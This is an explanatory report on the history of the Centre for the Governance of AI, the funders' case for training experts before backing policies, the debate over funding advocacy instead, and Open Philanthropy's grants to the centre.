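# The Centre for the Governance of AI: funding people before policies, and where its alumni went

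## What GovAI is and how it left Oxford

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a non-profit that studies how governments and companies should handle artificial intelligence, and trains people to work on that question. Its main office is in London, and it runs part of its training in Washington, DC. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, started the group that became GovAI at Yale University in 2016. The group soon moved to the University of Oxford, which it left in 2021. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its executive director, Ben Garfinkel, describes two kinds of work, which are analysis for decision-makers and the training of people who can ease the shortage of expertise in government and other institutions. The training makes GovAI unusual. For most of its history, nobody could say with much confidence which AI policies would do good, and its donors largely funded people who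 might be able to judge that later.

In *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe (2019) defined AI governance as the processes by which people make and carry out decisions about AI, including norms, policies, institutions and laws. He also gave the term a normative sense, meaning a good set of such processes, usually ones that are effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. People also use the term for the study of these processes. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The United Kingdom launched the first national one in 2023 (GovAI, *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024*, 2024) and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. These institutes, which later hired members of Dafoe's group, did not exist when the group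 began, and neither did Anthropic.

### From Yale to Oxford

GovAI dates its founding to 2016 in some documents and 2018 in others because its name changed several times, as its website explains. The Global Politics of AI Research Group formed at Yale in 2016, the Governance of AI Program followed at Oxford in 2017, and the Centre took its present name in 2018. Dafoe was affiliated with both universities for a time, and the slides for an early Dafoe talk, *Governing the AI Revolution*, list both affiliations. Garfinkel was a founding member of the Yale group.

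GovAI's host at Oxford was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to study large questions about the future of civilisation, including the risk of human extinction. Anders Sandberg, a long-serving researcher there, wrote its history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), after it closed. According to Sandberg, the institute had come to think that solving the technical problem of safe AI might not be enough, because getting people to develop and deploy it safely was a separate set of problems. Dafoe joined in 2017 to work on that second set. His programme became the largest team at the institute, which had around 40 staff at its peak.

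GovAI started in a university partly because its subject had so little standing of its own. Sandberg observes that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and FHI began with none of these. FHI's method was to take up a neglected topic early, show that researchers could make progress on it, attract able people, and let the topic go once it could stand alone. Oxford provided some of what the new field lacked. Dafoe was an associate professor, and his colleagues had addresses at the Faculty of Philosophy. In its 2019 annual report, GovAI named the Department of Computer Science and a new institute for AI ethics among its neighbours. Sandberg lists Dafoe among the FHI staff whom the UK parliament asked to present, and also records a presentation to the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. It is unclear how much these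 invitations were due to the Oxford name and how much to the scarcity of people who knew the subject.

### The 2018 research agenda

The group's founding text is *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda that Dafoe first drafted in July 2017 and released as version 1.0 in August 2018. It describes the field as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems. Dafoe separated governance from AI safety, which deals with the technical question of how to build AI. Governance deals with the institutions around the people who build and use AI: those people's goals and incentives, and whether they have the time, training and resources to act for everyone's benefit.

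Dafoe's premise was that AI would probably become superhuman at most important tasks within the century. He cited a survey of AI experts that put the chance of radically transformative AI at roughly 10% within a decade and 25% within two, though he warned in a footnote against treating such forecasts as especially reliable. He illustrated the stakes with a scenario in which a leading AI company concludes that one big push would give it, in 6 to 24 months, superhuman abilities in strategic areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research. The scenario raises questions about which abilities will arrive first, how hard it will be to build the system safely, what to advise the company or its government, and what agreements would stop firms and countries from racing each other. Dafoe saw the AI governance problem as preparing for that situation and for the other high-stakes consequences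 of advanced AI.

He sorted the questions into three clusters:

- **The technical landscape:** how fast and how broadly AI will progress, how to measure and forecast that progress, and how difficult safety will turn out to be.
- **AI politics:** job losses and inequality, surveillance and repression, public opinion, the point at which states might take control of AI development, and how to avoid or end an international race.
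- **Ideal governance:** which values a good system should serve, and what institutions could serve them.

Four catastrophic risks underlay the work. Advanced surveillance and manipulation could make totalitarian rule durable. AI could destabilise relations between great powers and lead to war, possibly nuclear war. Companies or states could build superhuman systems whose aims do not match human values. Even if the world avoided these three, competition could erode what people cared about, as each actor gave up a little more of it to keep pace with the rest.

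The agenda is long and contains very little advice. In the preface, Dafoe told readers not to expect strong guidance on which work to put first, and said this was deliberate. He thought the field needed a vast range of work, with each person specialising according to skill and interest, and estimated that a newcomer could need several months to get up to speed. The agenda can therefore be read as a list of roles to fill as well as a list of research questions. GovAI credits it with helping to define the field, though that is GovAI's assessment of its own work. The text did circulate among people who later became influential, including Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, who appears in Dafoe's acknowledgements.

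### The exit in 2021

In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. GovAI explained the consequences in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Oxford had said that Dafoe could not hold both appointments, and GovAI could remain an Oxford research centre only if he did, so the group chose to become a non-profit. GovAI said it had already been considering this because it would greatly reduce administrative overhead and because most of its members by then worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

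Sandberg says more bluntly that the team left to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the administration of the Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty had frozen fundraising and hiring at FHI from 2020, which GovAI did not mention in its announcement. The two accounts are compatible if the team had long wanted to leave because of the bureaucracy and the DeepMind job determined when it left, which seems the most likely reading. But both accounts come from the departing side, and Sandberg warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete.

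The slowness he describes became a joke. One FHI administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to move one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. A large part of a much bigger grant from Open Philanthropy, later GovAI's main funder, went unspent because the faculty lacked the capacity to process hires and then froze hiring. A hiring freeze stops the work of a group whose purpose is to bring new people into a field, whereas a group that produces papers can live with slow administration for a while.

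The EA Forum's reference entry *Centre for the Governance of AI* dates GovAI's departure from Oxford to June 2021, and the non-profit formally relaunched that October. In the annual report for 2021, Garfinkel, by then acting director, wrote that the biggest effect of the change was more flexibility in hiring, fundraising, operations and the design of programmes. GovAI planned to use that flexibility for more field-building, which means spending to increase the number, skill, standing and connections of people working on a subject.

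It is harder to tell how much academic standing GovAI lost by leaving Oxford University. After the separation, it stayed in the same Oxford building as FHI, and Garfinkel kept a research fellowship there. As late as May 2024, the core research team included academics whom GovAI did not employ. Its researchers continued to publish in *Science* and at leading machine-learning conferences. GovAI could no longer offer newcomers an Oxford post, though such a post may have mattered more in 2017, when the field had no other credentials to offer.

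Leaving Oxford also raised a conflict-of-interest problem that the university had, in effect, ruled out. The first plan was for Dafoe to co-lead the new organisation while working at DeepMind. A reader of the announcement asked how a body with such a leader could study the regulation of AI companies when regulation might lower Alphabet's share price. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict would recuse themselves and that no single sector would hold a majority on its board. By the October relaunch, Garfinkel led the organisation instead, and Dafoe became its president, an advisory role. Dafoe also chaired the advisory board and sat on it until 2024. GovAI stated in its conflict-of-interest policy from those years that it took no donations from for-profit organisations.

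### Full independence, London and Washington

GovAI was not legally independent for its first three years outside Oxford. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity later renamed Effective Ventures, acted as its fiscal sponsor, which meant that it lent GovAI its legal status and handled its administration. The charity's trustees had final authority over GovAI, and GovAI's own advisory board could only make recommendations. GovAI had described the arrangement as temporary from the start.

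The earlier arrangement ended in 2024. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes the new structure as a charity in the United States that wholly controls a non-profit company in the United Kingdom. The advisory board became a formal board of directors. Dafoe and Ajeya Cotra, another early adviser, stepped down, and the board invited the academics Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge to join.

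In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, FHI blamed growing "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Press coverage adds little independent evidence. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* attributes the closure to bureaucratic hurdles, but it relies on Sandberg's report. FHI lost most of its lead and junior researchers after 2020, while GovAI grew from ten named core team members at its 2021 relaunch to 25 by May 2024. GovAI could hardly have grown like that under the freeze if Dafoe had kept his Oxford post and the group had stayed.

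In April 2025 GovAI moved its UK office from Oxford to King's Cross in central London. It wanted to draw on a larger pool of candidates and be closer to policymakers and other organisations. Its first fellowship in Washington began that October, and it planned a permanent office there for 2026. It had 30 full-time staff at the end of 2024 and 40 a year later.

By late November 2026, GovAI's *Team* page listed 60 people, including 15 Research Scholars, who hold one-year visiting posts. Garfinkel remained executive director. The other leaders were Georg Arndt, chief of staff; Valerie Belu, director of talent; John Halstead, director of research; and Katherine Gilmore, head of operations. Halstead had joined as a Research Scholar. Markus Anderljung, who had led policy and research for several years, was now principal researcher.

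### Who counts as an alumnus

The same page lists 26 affiliates below the staff. Some used to work at GovAI, including Dafoe, Elizabeth Seger, a former Research Scholar now at the Tony Blair Institute, and Jade Leung, who helped to found and lead the organisation and is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute and the prime minister's AI adviser. Others appear to have built their careers elsewhere and to be connected with GovAI as outside experts, so counting all 26 as alumni would overstate GovAI's role in their careers. For example, Hiski Haukkala directs the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, and Richard Danzig is a senior fellow at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

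"Alumnus" here therefore means a former GovAI staff member, Research Scholar or Seasonal Fellow (a participant in its three-month supervised fellowship), including those from the Oxford years. Being an affiliate, co-author or board member is not enough to qualify. Leung counts because of the job rather than the affiliation. Lennart Heim counts once, although he held a fellowship, a Research Scholar post and a staff position before leaving for the think tank RAND. Helen Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, does not count as an alumna for sitting on GovAI's board.

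The rule still counts very different people as alumni, such as a founder who spent years building the organisation and a fellow who spent three months there on a single project. GovAI often uses the word more narrowly. Its published figures on career outcomes cover only former fellows, so they exclude staff such as Dafoe and Leung.

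## The argument for funding people before policies

In September 2020, while GovAI was still part of Oxford, Dafoe argued for funding AI governance research in an essay titled *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*. He wrote it mainly for longtermists, who give great weight to how present choices affect the distant future. Although he led a research group, he thought most of the value of such research lay outside its findings.

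### Research as preparation for later decisions

Dafoe started from uncertainty about what kind of technology advanced AI would be. In what he called the superintelligence perspective, the danger comes from a machine agent far more capable than any human, and the few groups likely to build it matter most. In the ecology perspective, many different systems, some like agents and others more like services or companies, together outdo people at important tasks. In the general-purpose-technology perspective, AI resembles electricity or steam power. Even fairly mundane systems could then lower wages, make surveillance cheap or undermine nuclear deterrence, often without anyone in particular being at fault, just as no one person is to blame for the urban sprawl and climate change that followed the combustion engine.

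Dafoe gave weight to several views of AI's future, so he wanted a field with many kinds of expert and close ties to computer science, social science and policymaking. Someone who expected only superintelligence could concentrate on a handful of laboratories.

Dafoe then described a two-stage model of how research affects the world, which he called the asset-decision model. Researchers first produce assets. Later, those assets help somebody with power (a chief executive, a general, a diplomat, a head of state) make a good decision. He counted technical solutions and insights into strategy as assets, but also a shared sense of the risks, a more cooperative outlook, competent and well-motivated advisers, and the credibility and connections that get those advisers a hearing.

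People disagree about which assets deserve money. On the product model, a donor funds research mainly for written answers to specific, important questions. Dafoe thought this suited applied research on a well-defined problem, and his example was the Covid-19 vaccine, where anyone could see in advance what the product would be and why the world needed it. On the field-building model, which he preferred, most of the value lies in the growth of a community of people who know the subject and have standing in it. He estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from assets other than the research product, and he listed five of them:

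- diverse expertise that researchers bring to AI governance from other subjects;
- the competence that researchers gain as a by-product of their work;
- authority and prestige for people with thoughtful views on long-term risks;
- growth of the field itself, through wider networks, access to talent, better career paths and more room for junior people;
- the screening, training, credentialing and placing of junior researchers.

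Dafoe did not derive the 80%, and no obvious measurement could check it. For technical AI safety, he put the research product's share higher, though still below half. He warned that researchers have reasons to favour the product model, since grant-makers like concrete promises and academic careers depend on publications. The opposite bias is just as easy to imagine, because a group that adopts the field-building model can think well of itself even when nobody acts on its papers. The only check is to follow what its people go on to do.

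A researcher might spend the day the same way under either model. Dafoe thought that producing good research could still be the best way to build the field, and he compared this to government funding of basic science. Officials award grants on the merits of the research, but the policy case for the funding rests largely on by-products such as national expertise, talent networks and spin-off companies. The models differ more over whom a donor should fund and what should count as success.

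### The attempt to control nuclear weapons

Dafoe's main example was the international control of AI, which he considered one of the most important problems in the field. He predicted that any blueprint written many years ahead would almost certainly fail, because so much would depend on which governments were strong, what the risks looked like and where anyone could exert control. He still thought the attempt worthwhile, and said he had learned a great deal about the problem that he could not easily write down but could apply when a particular situation arose.

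Dafoe's precedent was the effort to control nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and so helped others, among them the physicist Leo Szilard, to see early that the world would need some form of global control. But the outcome in 1945 and 1946 depended on details that nobody could have planned for, including American and Soviet bargaining over Eastern Europe, espionage, the engineering of the weapons, the rules of the new United Nations, commercial interest in nuclear energy, and the personalities involved. Dafoe regarded the Acheson–Lilienthal Report as the most serious plan for international control. In his account, it could not have existed without the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer, General Leslie Groves almost scuttled it, and Bernard Baruch distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concluded that a field hoping to help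 at such a moment needs experts on a wide range of subjects who can adapt their knowledge to the problem at hand and whom the people in power already trust.

This history supports the claim that the people involved matter enormously, but it is mixed evidence for field-building. The negotiations failed even with Bush and Oppenheimer available. Both had gained their expertise and access by working on the wartime bomb project, and no donor had trained them in advance as arms-control advisers. Groves was also an expert with access, and he made things worse. Dafoe says in a footnote that Groves used a monopoly on information to spread the false belief among American decision-makers that the country would keep its nuclear monopoly for a long time.

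In another footnote, Dafoe said that the product model becomes more appropriate as particular governance problems become clearer, grow urgent and require a written solution. His extreme example was drafting a constitution for an important new institution, and even there he expected the drafters' tacit knowledge to play a critical role. He made the 80% estimate for a young field, two years before ChatGPT launched, and by his own reasoning the share should fall as governments begin to write rules.

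### Sign uncertainty and a $1 million grant

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, reached a similar position as a grantmaker. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), he described the aim as better outcomes from transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Donors can pursue that aim only by funding intermediate goals, such as a law or a technical standard, and Muehlhauser often could not tell whether achieving one would help.

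Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or it might raise them by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Faster AI progress might bring growth that eases political conflict, or it might leave too little time to develop and test safeguards. This doubt is worse than doubt about whether a campaign will succeed. Muehlhauser called it sign uncertainty, because the donor does not know whether the result will be positive or negative.

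He worked out the cost in a footnote. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of achieving roughly nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 a unit. If the chance of benefit stays at 40% but there is a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm and a 40% chance of no effect, the expected value is 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units, or $50,000 a unit. The last two rows below extend his calculation beyond what he published.

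| Chance of no effect | Chance of −100 units | Chance of +100 units | Expected units | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 40% | 40 | $25,000 |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 20 | $50,000 |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 10 | $100,000 |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 0 | none at any price |

Muehlhauser presented this as normal cost-benefit analysis. It mattered because Open Philanthropy wanted each grant's expected benefit per dollar to exceed a threshold, so a goal that was twice as likely to help as to harm could still fall short. He had encountered the problem more often in grants for governance than in grants for technical AI alignment.

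Sign uncertainty also limits what Open Philanthropy calls hits-based giving. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that the funder would support work with a more than 90% chance of failure, since a few enormous successes can make up for many failures. But that reasoning assumes that a failed project loses only the money. A 10% chance of 1,000 units of good is worth 100 units. If the same project is equally likely to do 1,000 units of harm, it is worth nothing. Open Philanthropy chose the essay's historical examples by the size of their impact, setting aside whether it was positive. The funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, now cites the Green Revolution in farming, the contraceptive pill and the polio vaccine as its examples of success. At least the pill and the vaccine are products in Dafoe's sense, made to solve a clear problem, so they are weak evidence for building a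 field before anyone knows what it should recommend.

Muehlhauser responded by spreading the money over four kinds of work. He funded research into how AI might develop and which intermediate goals would be good to reach, citing the grants to GovAI as an example. He funded field-building through scholarships, career advice and, again, GovAI. He paid for research and advocacy on goals he had come to trust, such as better methods for gaining high assurance in AI systems. He also paid for training and advice to governments, at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology among other places. Advocacy was on the list from the start, but there was little to advocate because his views on the goals were still changing and he had no concrete list of ones he trusted.

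His case and Dafoe's are not independent, since Dafoe thanked Muehlhauser for input on the 2020 essay and Muehlhauser cited the essay as overlapping with his own priorities. But Muehlhauser explained why a donor should hesitate to pick a policy, while Dafoe described what to fund in the meantime.

### What an expert's judgement is worth

Those two halves are linked because a person can wait for evidence before deciding, whereas a donor who backs a policy today has already decided. A hypothetical example, which comes from neither of them, shows how much being able to wait is worth.

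Suppose a policy is worth either +100 or −100 units, with equal chance, and nobody can yet tell which. Getting it adopted today is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0. The donor trains an expert instead, who will later study the policy and either back it, in which case it passes, or drop it, in which case nothing happens. The expert judges rightly with probability q. If the policy is good, the expert backs it with probability q and gains 100 units. If it is bad, the expert mistakenly backs it with probability 1 − q and loses 100. The expected value is

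0.5 × 100q − 0.5 × 100(1 − q) = 50(2q − 1).

An expert who is right 70% of the time (q = 0.7) is worth 20 units. A perfect expert is worth 50, because half the time the right decision is to do nothing. At q = 0.5 the expert does no better than a coin flip and is worth nothing, and at q = 0.4 funding the expert leads to a loss of 10 units.

Influence only multiplies this value. If the expert has a chance c of reaching a post where their opinion settles the matter, the value becomes 50c(2q − 1). Raising c therefore increases the value when q is above one half and reduces it when q is below. Several of the assets on Dafoe's list, such as prestige, networks and placement, mainly raise c, while competence and careful screening raise q. A programme that places people well but selects them poorly could be worse than one that places nobody.

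Incentives also affect q. If the expert backs whatever their employer wants in half of all cases, and the employer always wants the policy, then in those cases the expert is right only by luck, half the time. Overall accuracy falls from 0.7 to 0.6, and the value falls from 20 units to 10. If the employer profits exactly when the policy harms everybody else, accuracy can drop below one half, however clever the expert is. This is a practical worry for a field whose members move between research groups, governments and the companies those governments may regulate.

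More experts help to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three experts judge independently, each with probability q = 0.7 of being right, the majority is right about 78% of the time, and following it is worth about 28 units, compared with 20 for following one expert. If all three learned the same errors from the same teachers, following the majority is worth no more than following one of them.

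Of the example's assumptions, the even odds that the policy is good are the most favourable to funding the expert. If the policy is instead good with probability p, backing it today is worth 100(2p − 1) and leaving the decision to the expert is worth 100(p + q − 1), so the expert is the better choice only if q is larger than p. For a policy that is 80% likely to be good, backing it now is worth 60 units, while funding an expert who is right 70% of the time is worth 50. (An expert who took the 80% into account would back the policy anyway, so funding the expert would only delay support for it.) Dafoe's concession about concrete problems follows the same logic. The case for funding experts over policies weakens as the policies become easier to judge, and most of the later debate about the strategy is about how large p has become.

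### Waiting for clarity

A donor who accepts all of this might still save the money for later. If people will understand AI much better in ten years, a dollar spent then on a policy known to be beneficial could do more good than a dollar spent now on general preparation. By then, an expert trained in 2020 may have left the field or specialized in a kind of AI that turned out not to matter.

The usual reply is that nobody can buy expertise and trust at short notice. Dafoe makes this point with his nuclear example, and the best historical support comes from bioethics. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, studied how philanthropists had helped young fields grow, partly because Open Philanthropy expected to apply the lessons to AI. In the 1960s, new procedures such as heart transplants, together with scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, raised ethical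 questions that American doctors mostly did not want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took them up full-time. The Rockefeller Foundation gave substantial early money to the Hastings Center, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for the creation of the Kennedy Institute of Ethics in 1971, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. When government commissions and court cases followed in the 1970s and 1980s, these people were the recognised experts. They shaped early laws and rulings and wrote the textbooks. None of the 94 medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools required one in medical ethics or bioethics.

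A donor who had waited for the court cases would have been too late. Muehlhauser also thought the early funders were lucky, because they did the obvious things and happened to find a space that organised medicine had left empty. The size of the bioethicists' influence doesn't show whether it was good. Early bioethicists tended to be more cautious about new treatments than doctors were, and the laws and rulings from that time still have an outsized effect. In the constructed example's terms, they had a very high c, and people still disagree about their q.

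Muehlhauser studied his other cases more quickly and, by his own description, more impressionistically. He found that the obvious methods, such as fellowships, conferences, professorships and research centres, often work. Decades of investment in academics and the spread of their ideas contributed to the rise of neoliberalism, though he doubted that this approach would work as well for ideas that do not benefit wealthy funders. The funders of the American conservative legal movement criticised their own strategy, changed it and then succeeded. Fields also differed in how much of their growth came from deliberate effort rather than outside events. The cost of starting an institution varies widely too. Open Philanthropy compared two American think tanks and found that one's founding funder committed $175,000 for its first year, in 1981, while the other's committed $25 million over five years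 in 2001.

Strategic clarity also depends on having people to do the research. The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* went to 229 people in October and November 2022, and 107 replied. Its organisers chose people they believed knew the subject, and ran the survey because they saw limited strategic clarity as a key bottleneck. A donor who had waited for such results before funding anyone would have had far fewer people to ask.

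By the following spring, it was somewhat clearer which policies to support. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) wrote that much had changed and listed policies he now thought would improve the odds of a good outcome, including licences for developing the most capable models, independent safety tests, incident reporting and clearer liability for harm. None of the ideas was original to him, and experts had begun to draft the details of most of them, which suggests that people in the field had been doing useful work. But he was writing after rapid advances in AI, which a donor who had waited instead of funding people would also have seen.

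He remained far from certain, and warned that any of the twelve could still turn out to do net harm. In a footnote, he said that a year earlier he had weakly favoured government subsidies for American chip manufacturing and AI research, but now weakly believed they did more harm than good. He also disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board, without pay or shares. His list would have regulated Anthropic, so the question of incentives applied to the funder's own staff as well as to the people they funded. More recently, Marsh wrote in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that it was still hard to work out which policies would help, because some proposals look excellent at first but fail when their effects are traced through a detailed scenario.

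It can make sense to wait before committing to a particular policy. There is less reason to delay training people, because training takes years and decisions about AI will be made whether or not experts are ready. The case for waiting is stronger if most of the people trained move on before any important decision comes up.

### Paying for advocacy instead

Jason Green-Lowe thought the field had already waited too long. He had led the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety legislation, before moving to the research-training programme MATS. In 2025 he published a series of essays arguing that donors were funding far too much research and far too little advocacy. In the series summary, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he put the ratio at three researchers for every advocate.

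Green-Lowe's own count came to 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates working on AI governance in the United States, or about 3.6 to one. He compiled it from organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles, judged quickly whom to include, and did not publish the list of names. The count has a large gap as a measure of the field-building strategy because it excludes government employees. Researchers who moved into a ministry or an AI safety institute were therefore not counted, although such moves are much of what the donors hoped for. He also counted only organisations based in the United States, which excluded GovAI. Even so, a moderately different method would probably not have found three advocates for every researcher.

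Green-Lowe made the argument most fully in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025). Company executives get much of the profit and prestige from releasing a model early, while other people bear much of the harm if it goes wrong. He argued that more research will not change those incentives, because experts already understand them well enough. Laws can change them, but people have to promote those laws. He thought an organisation should put most of its staff on its central task, which in AI governance was advocacy.

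He then challenged Muehlhauser's uncertainty, writing that such radical doubt suits the very beginning of a field but had become an excuse by 2025. He argued that some policies plainly had positive expected value, above all a rule requiring developers to get a second opinion before deploying a billion-dollar model. That opinion could come from an auditor, an insurer, a regulator or an internal safety researcher with legal protection. He estimated that a strict regime would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion. He compared this with a 0.1% chance of avoiding a billion deaths, which is worth $1 trillion at $1 million a life.

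The calculation has no term for harm. If the same rules also had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe of the same size, for instance by passing the lead to less careful developers, the expected benefit would be zero, as in Muehlhauser's footnote. Green-Lowe answered that an objector has to name a specific harm and show that it is likely, and he went through the candidates. He did not believe that companies would move abroad over modest rules when they would not even leave expensive cities to save on rent. An audit costs little compared with training a large model, so it should not drive out smaller competitors. Rules may become obsolete, but a future campaign would face the same difficulty, and the technology would probably be moving faster by then. These are good answers for light rules such as audits and whistleblower protection. They are weaker for the heavier measures on Muehlhauser's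 list, such as export controls on software or licences for large clusters of chips, because those measures are largely meant to affect other countries.

Advocacy can also backfire. Green-Lowe thought that ordinary courtesy and about four hours of training per person would prevent most of the damage, including the danger of tying AI safety to one political party. One reader replied that the damage had already happened without any partisan blunders. In this reader's account, advocates took technocratic proposals to the Biden administration because it was in power, and Republicans turned against the cause simply because the administration adopted some of them. Green-Lowe thought the opposition was weaker than the reader claimed, and blamed the choice to work through an executive order without Republican support. But he also said that the order had tended to hurt the chances of passing further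 policies. If so, well-meaning and competent people made a damaging mistake about how to advocate, and an advocate's judgement needs the same scrutiny as a researcher's.

Evidence from earlier fields partly supports each side. Muehlhauser found that supporters of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology turned to popular outreach before doing much scientific work, and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields. The resulting hostility may have stunted both fields. That is a reason to do research first, although outreach is less risky for a field with a decade of work behind it.

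Muehlhauser's 2020 post opens with a case that better supports Green-Lowe's argument. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the danger of loose nuclear weapons, and Ash Carter and colleagues wrote a report for it. Carter briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then stayed behind with their staff to draft the bill. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. The report mattered, as did Carter's expertise and access and the willingness to turn a finding into legislation. But hardly anyone doubted that keeping warheads away from terrorists was good, so p in the constructed example was close to 1 and there was nothing to gain by holding back.

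The two camps are closer than the titles of their essays suggest. Green-Lowe granted that a new field needs some abstract research, but held that this work was largely complete. He told critics he had no objection to a community that proposes five or ten times as many ideas as it drafts into policies, provided it does not also spend five or ten times as long discussing them. Muehlhauser had always been willing to fund advocacy once he trusted the goal. The camps still disagree about how many goals now deserve that trust and how much time is left. Green-Lowe seems to have the stronger case on the lighter measures, since several of them were on Muehlhauser's own list two years earlier. That does not make training a mistake, because somebody has to write the rules and run the audits, but it is harder to defend a strategy that trains people mainly so that they can decide later whether any rules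 are needed.

### How the funder describes the strategy now

In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Coefficient Giving's leaders Berger and Oehlsen give the same account of the early years. They write that few obvious interventions existed when the funder began work on AI safety in 2015 and that, because of the uncertainty Muehlhauser had described, it supported academic research, new institutions and training for people who wanted to work on the problem. It gave grantees a good deal of freedom, and many of them disagreed about what the risks were and how to reduce them. Berger and Oehlsen call this a feature of the approach. The constructed example supports them, since experts who err in different directions are more useful together than experts who all think alike. The 2020 post, which they quote, shows that the reasoning was in place at the time, which matters because a funder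 has every incentive to make its past look deliberate.

In 2020 a large part of the reason to fund people was that nobody knew which policies to support, but now it is that too few people are available to do work that Berger and Oehlsen already believe in. They still see substantial uncertainty and disagreement among experts, yet they now divide the work into three parts: visibility into what AI systems can do, technical and policy safeguards, and the capacity of the field. Under safeguards they name proposals they find valuable, including California's SB 53, which requires large developers to adopt certain safety practices. Training comes under capacity, and they defend it by pointing to a severe shortage. Climate science has tens of thousands of researchers, whereas AI safety has to build up its expertise against a deadline. If the aim is to fill that shortage, a trained person is worth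 funding only if the post would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to somebody less able.

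## Who paid, how much and on what terms

Open Philanthropy granted GovAI at least $15.8 million between May 2020 and June 2025. Only about $3 million of that came before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. More than 60% came in the last nine months, when governments and companies were already hiring people who understood AI.

Open Philanthropy investigates and recommends grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, pays for most of them. Both organisations publish records of the grants, and Longterm Wiki (2026), an online database, copies those records.

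| Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $450,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| December 2021 | $2,537,600 over two years | Field-building | Open Philanthropy |
| September 2022 | $50,532 | Workshop on computing power | Longterm Wiki |
| May 2023 | $3,000,000 | General support | Good Ventures |
| October 2024 | $2,500,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
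| November 2024 | $400,000 over two years | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2024 | $600,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2025 | $2,995,207 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2025 | $441,613 | Field-building | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2025 | $2,800,000 | General support | Good Ventures |

These grants, plus $19,200 for a research assistant, total $15,794,152. The October 2024 date is inferred from Open Philanthropy's statement that one of the November grants followed support in October.

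The May 2023 grant grew from $1.5 million, the size Open Philanthropy gave after an update in March 2024, to $3 million, the size Good Ventures gives after another update that July. Adding the two figures would count the original $1.5 million twice. The two February 2025 entries seem to be separate money. According to Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*, the larger entry combines two grants that continued earlier general support, while the $441,613 entry continued the 2021 field-building grant.

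The total is a minimum. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) mentions another grant in May 2025 without giving its size. GovAI must also have had other funding, because it grew to 60 people by November 2026 and the money in the table could not have covered that growth for long.

### General support and the routes it took

Hardly any of this money paid for a particular piece of work. General support, which a recipient can spend on anything within its mission, made up 81% of the total. Field-building made up another 19%, and the workshop and research assistant together came to less than 0.5%. One would expect this pattern from a funder that had accepted the case for backing people before policies.

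Open Philanthropy labelled its 2021 grant as field-building and its June 2025 grant as general support, but it described them in almost the same words, saying that GovAI would use each for research and for a talent pipeline. The records therefore do not show how much of the money went into training people and how much into papers.

The 2020 grant was nominally for general support, but GovAI already planned to use it to bring in two senior researchers and a postdoc as visitors. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the pros and cons of the grant much as it had in past write-ups, and that the amount came from the combined judgements of the committee members who reviewed the proposal.

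That grant reached GovAI through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that handles spending for university research groups. The indirect route makes sense, since one small grant at the team's institute had taken 308 emails. Later grants went through GovAI's fiscal sponsor until GovAI had its own charity in 2024. Adding these charities' accounts to the funders' would count the same money twice.

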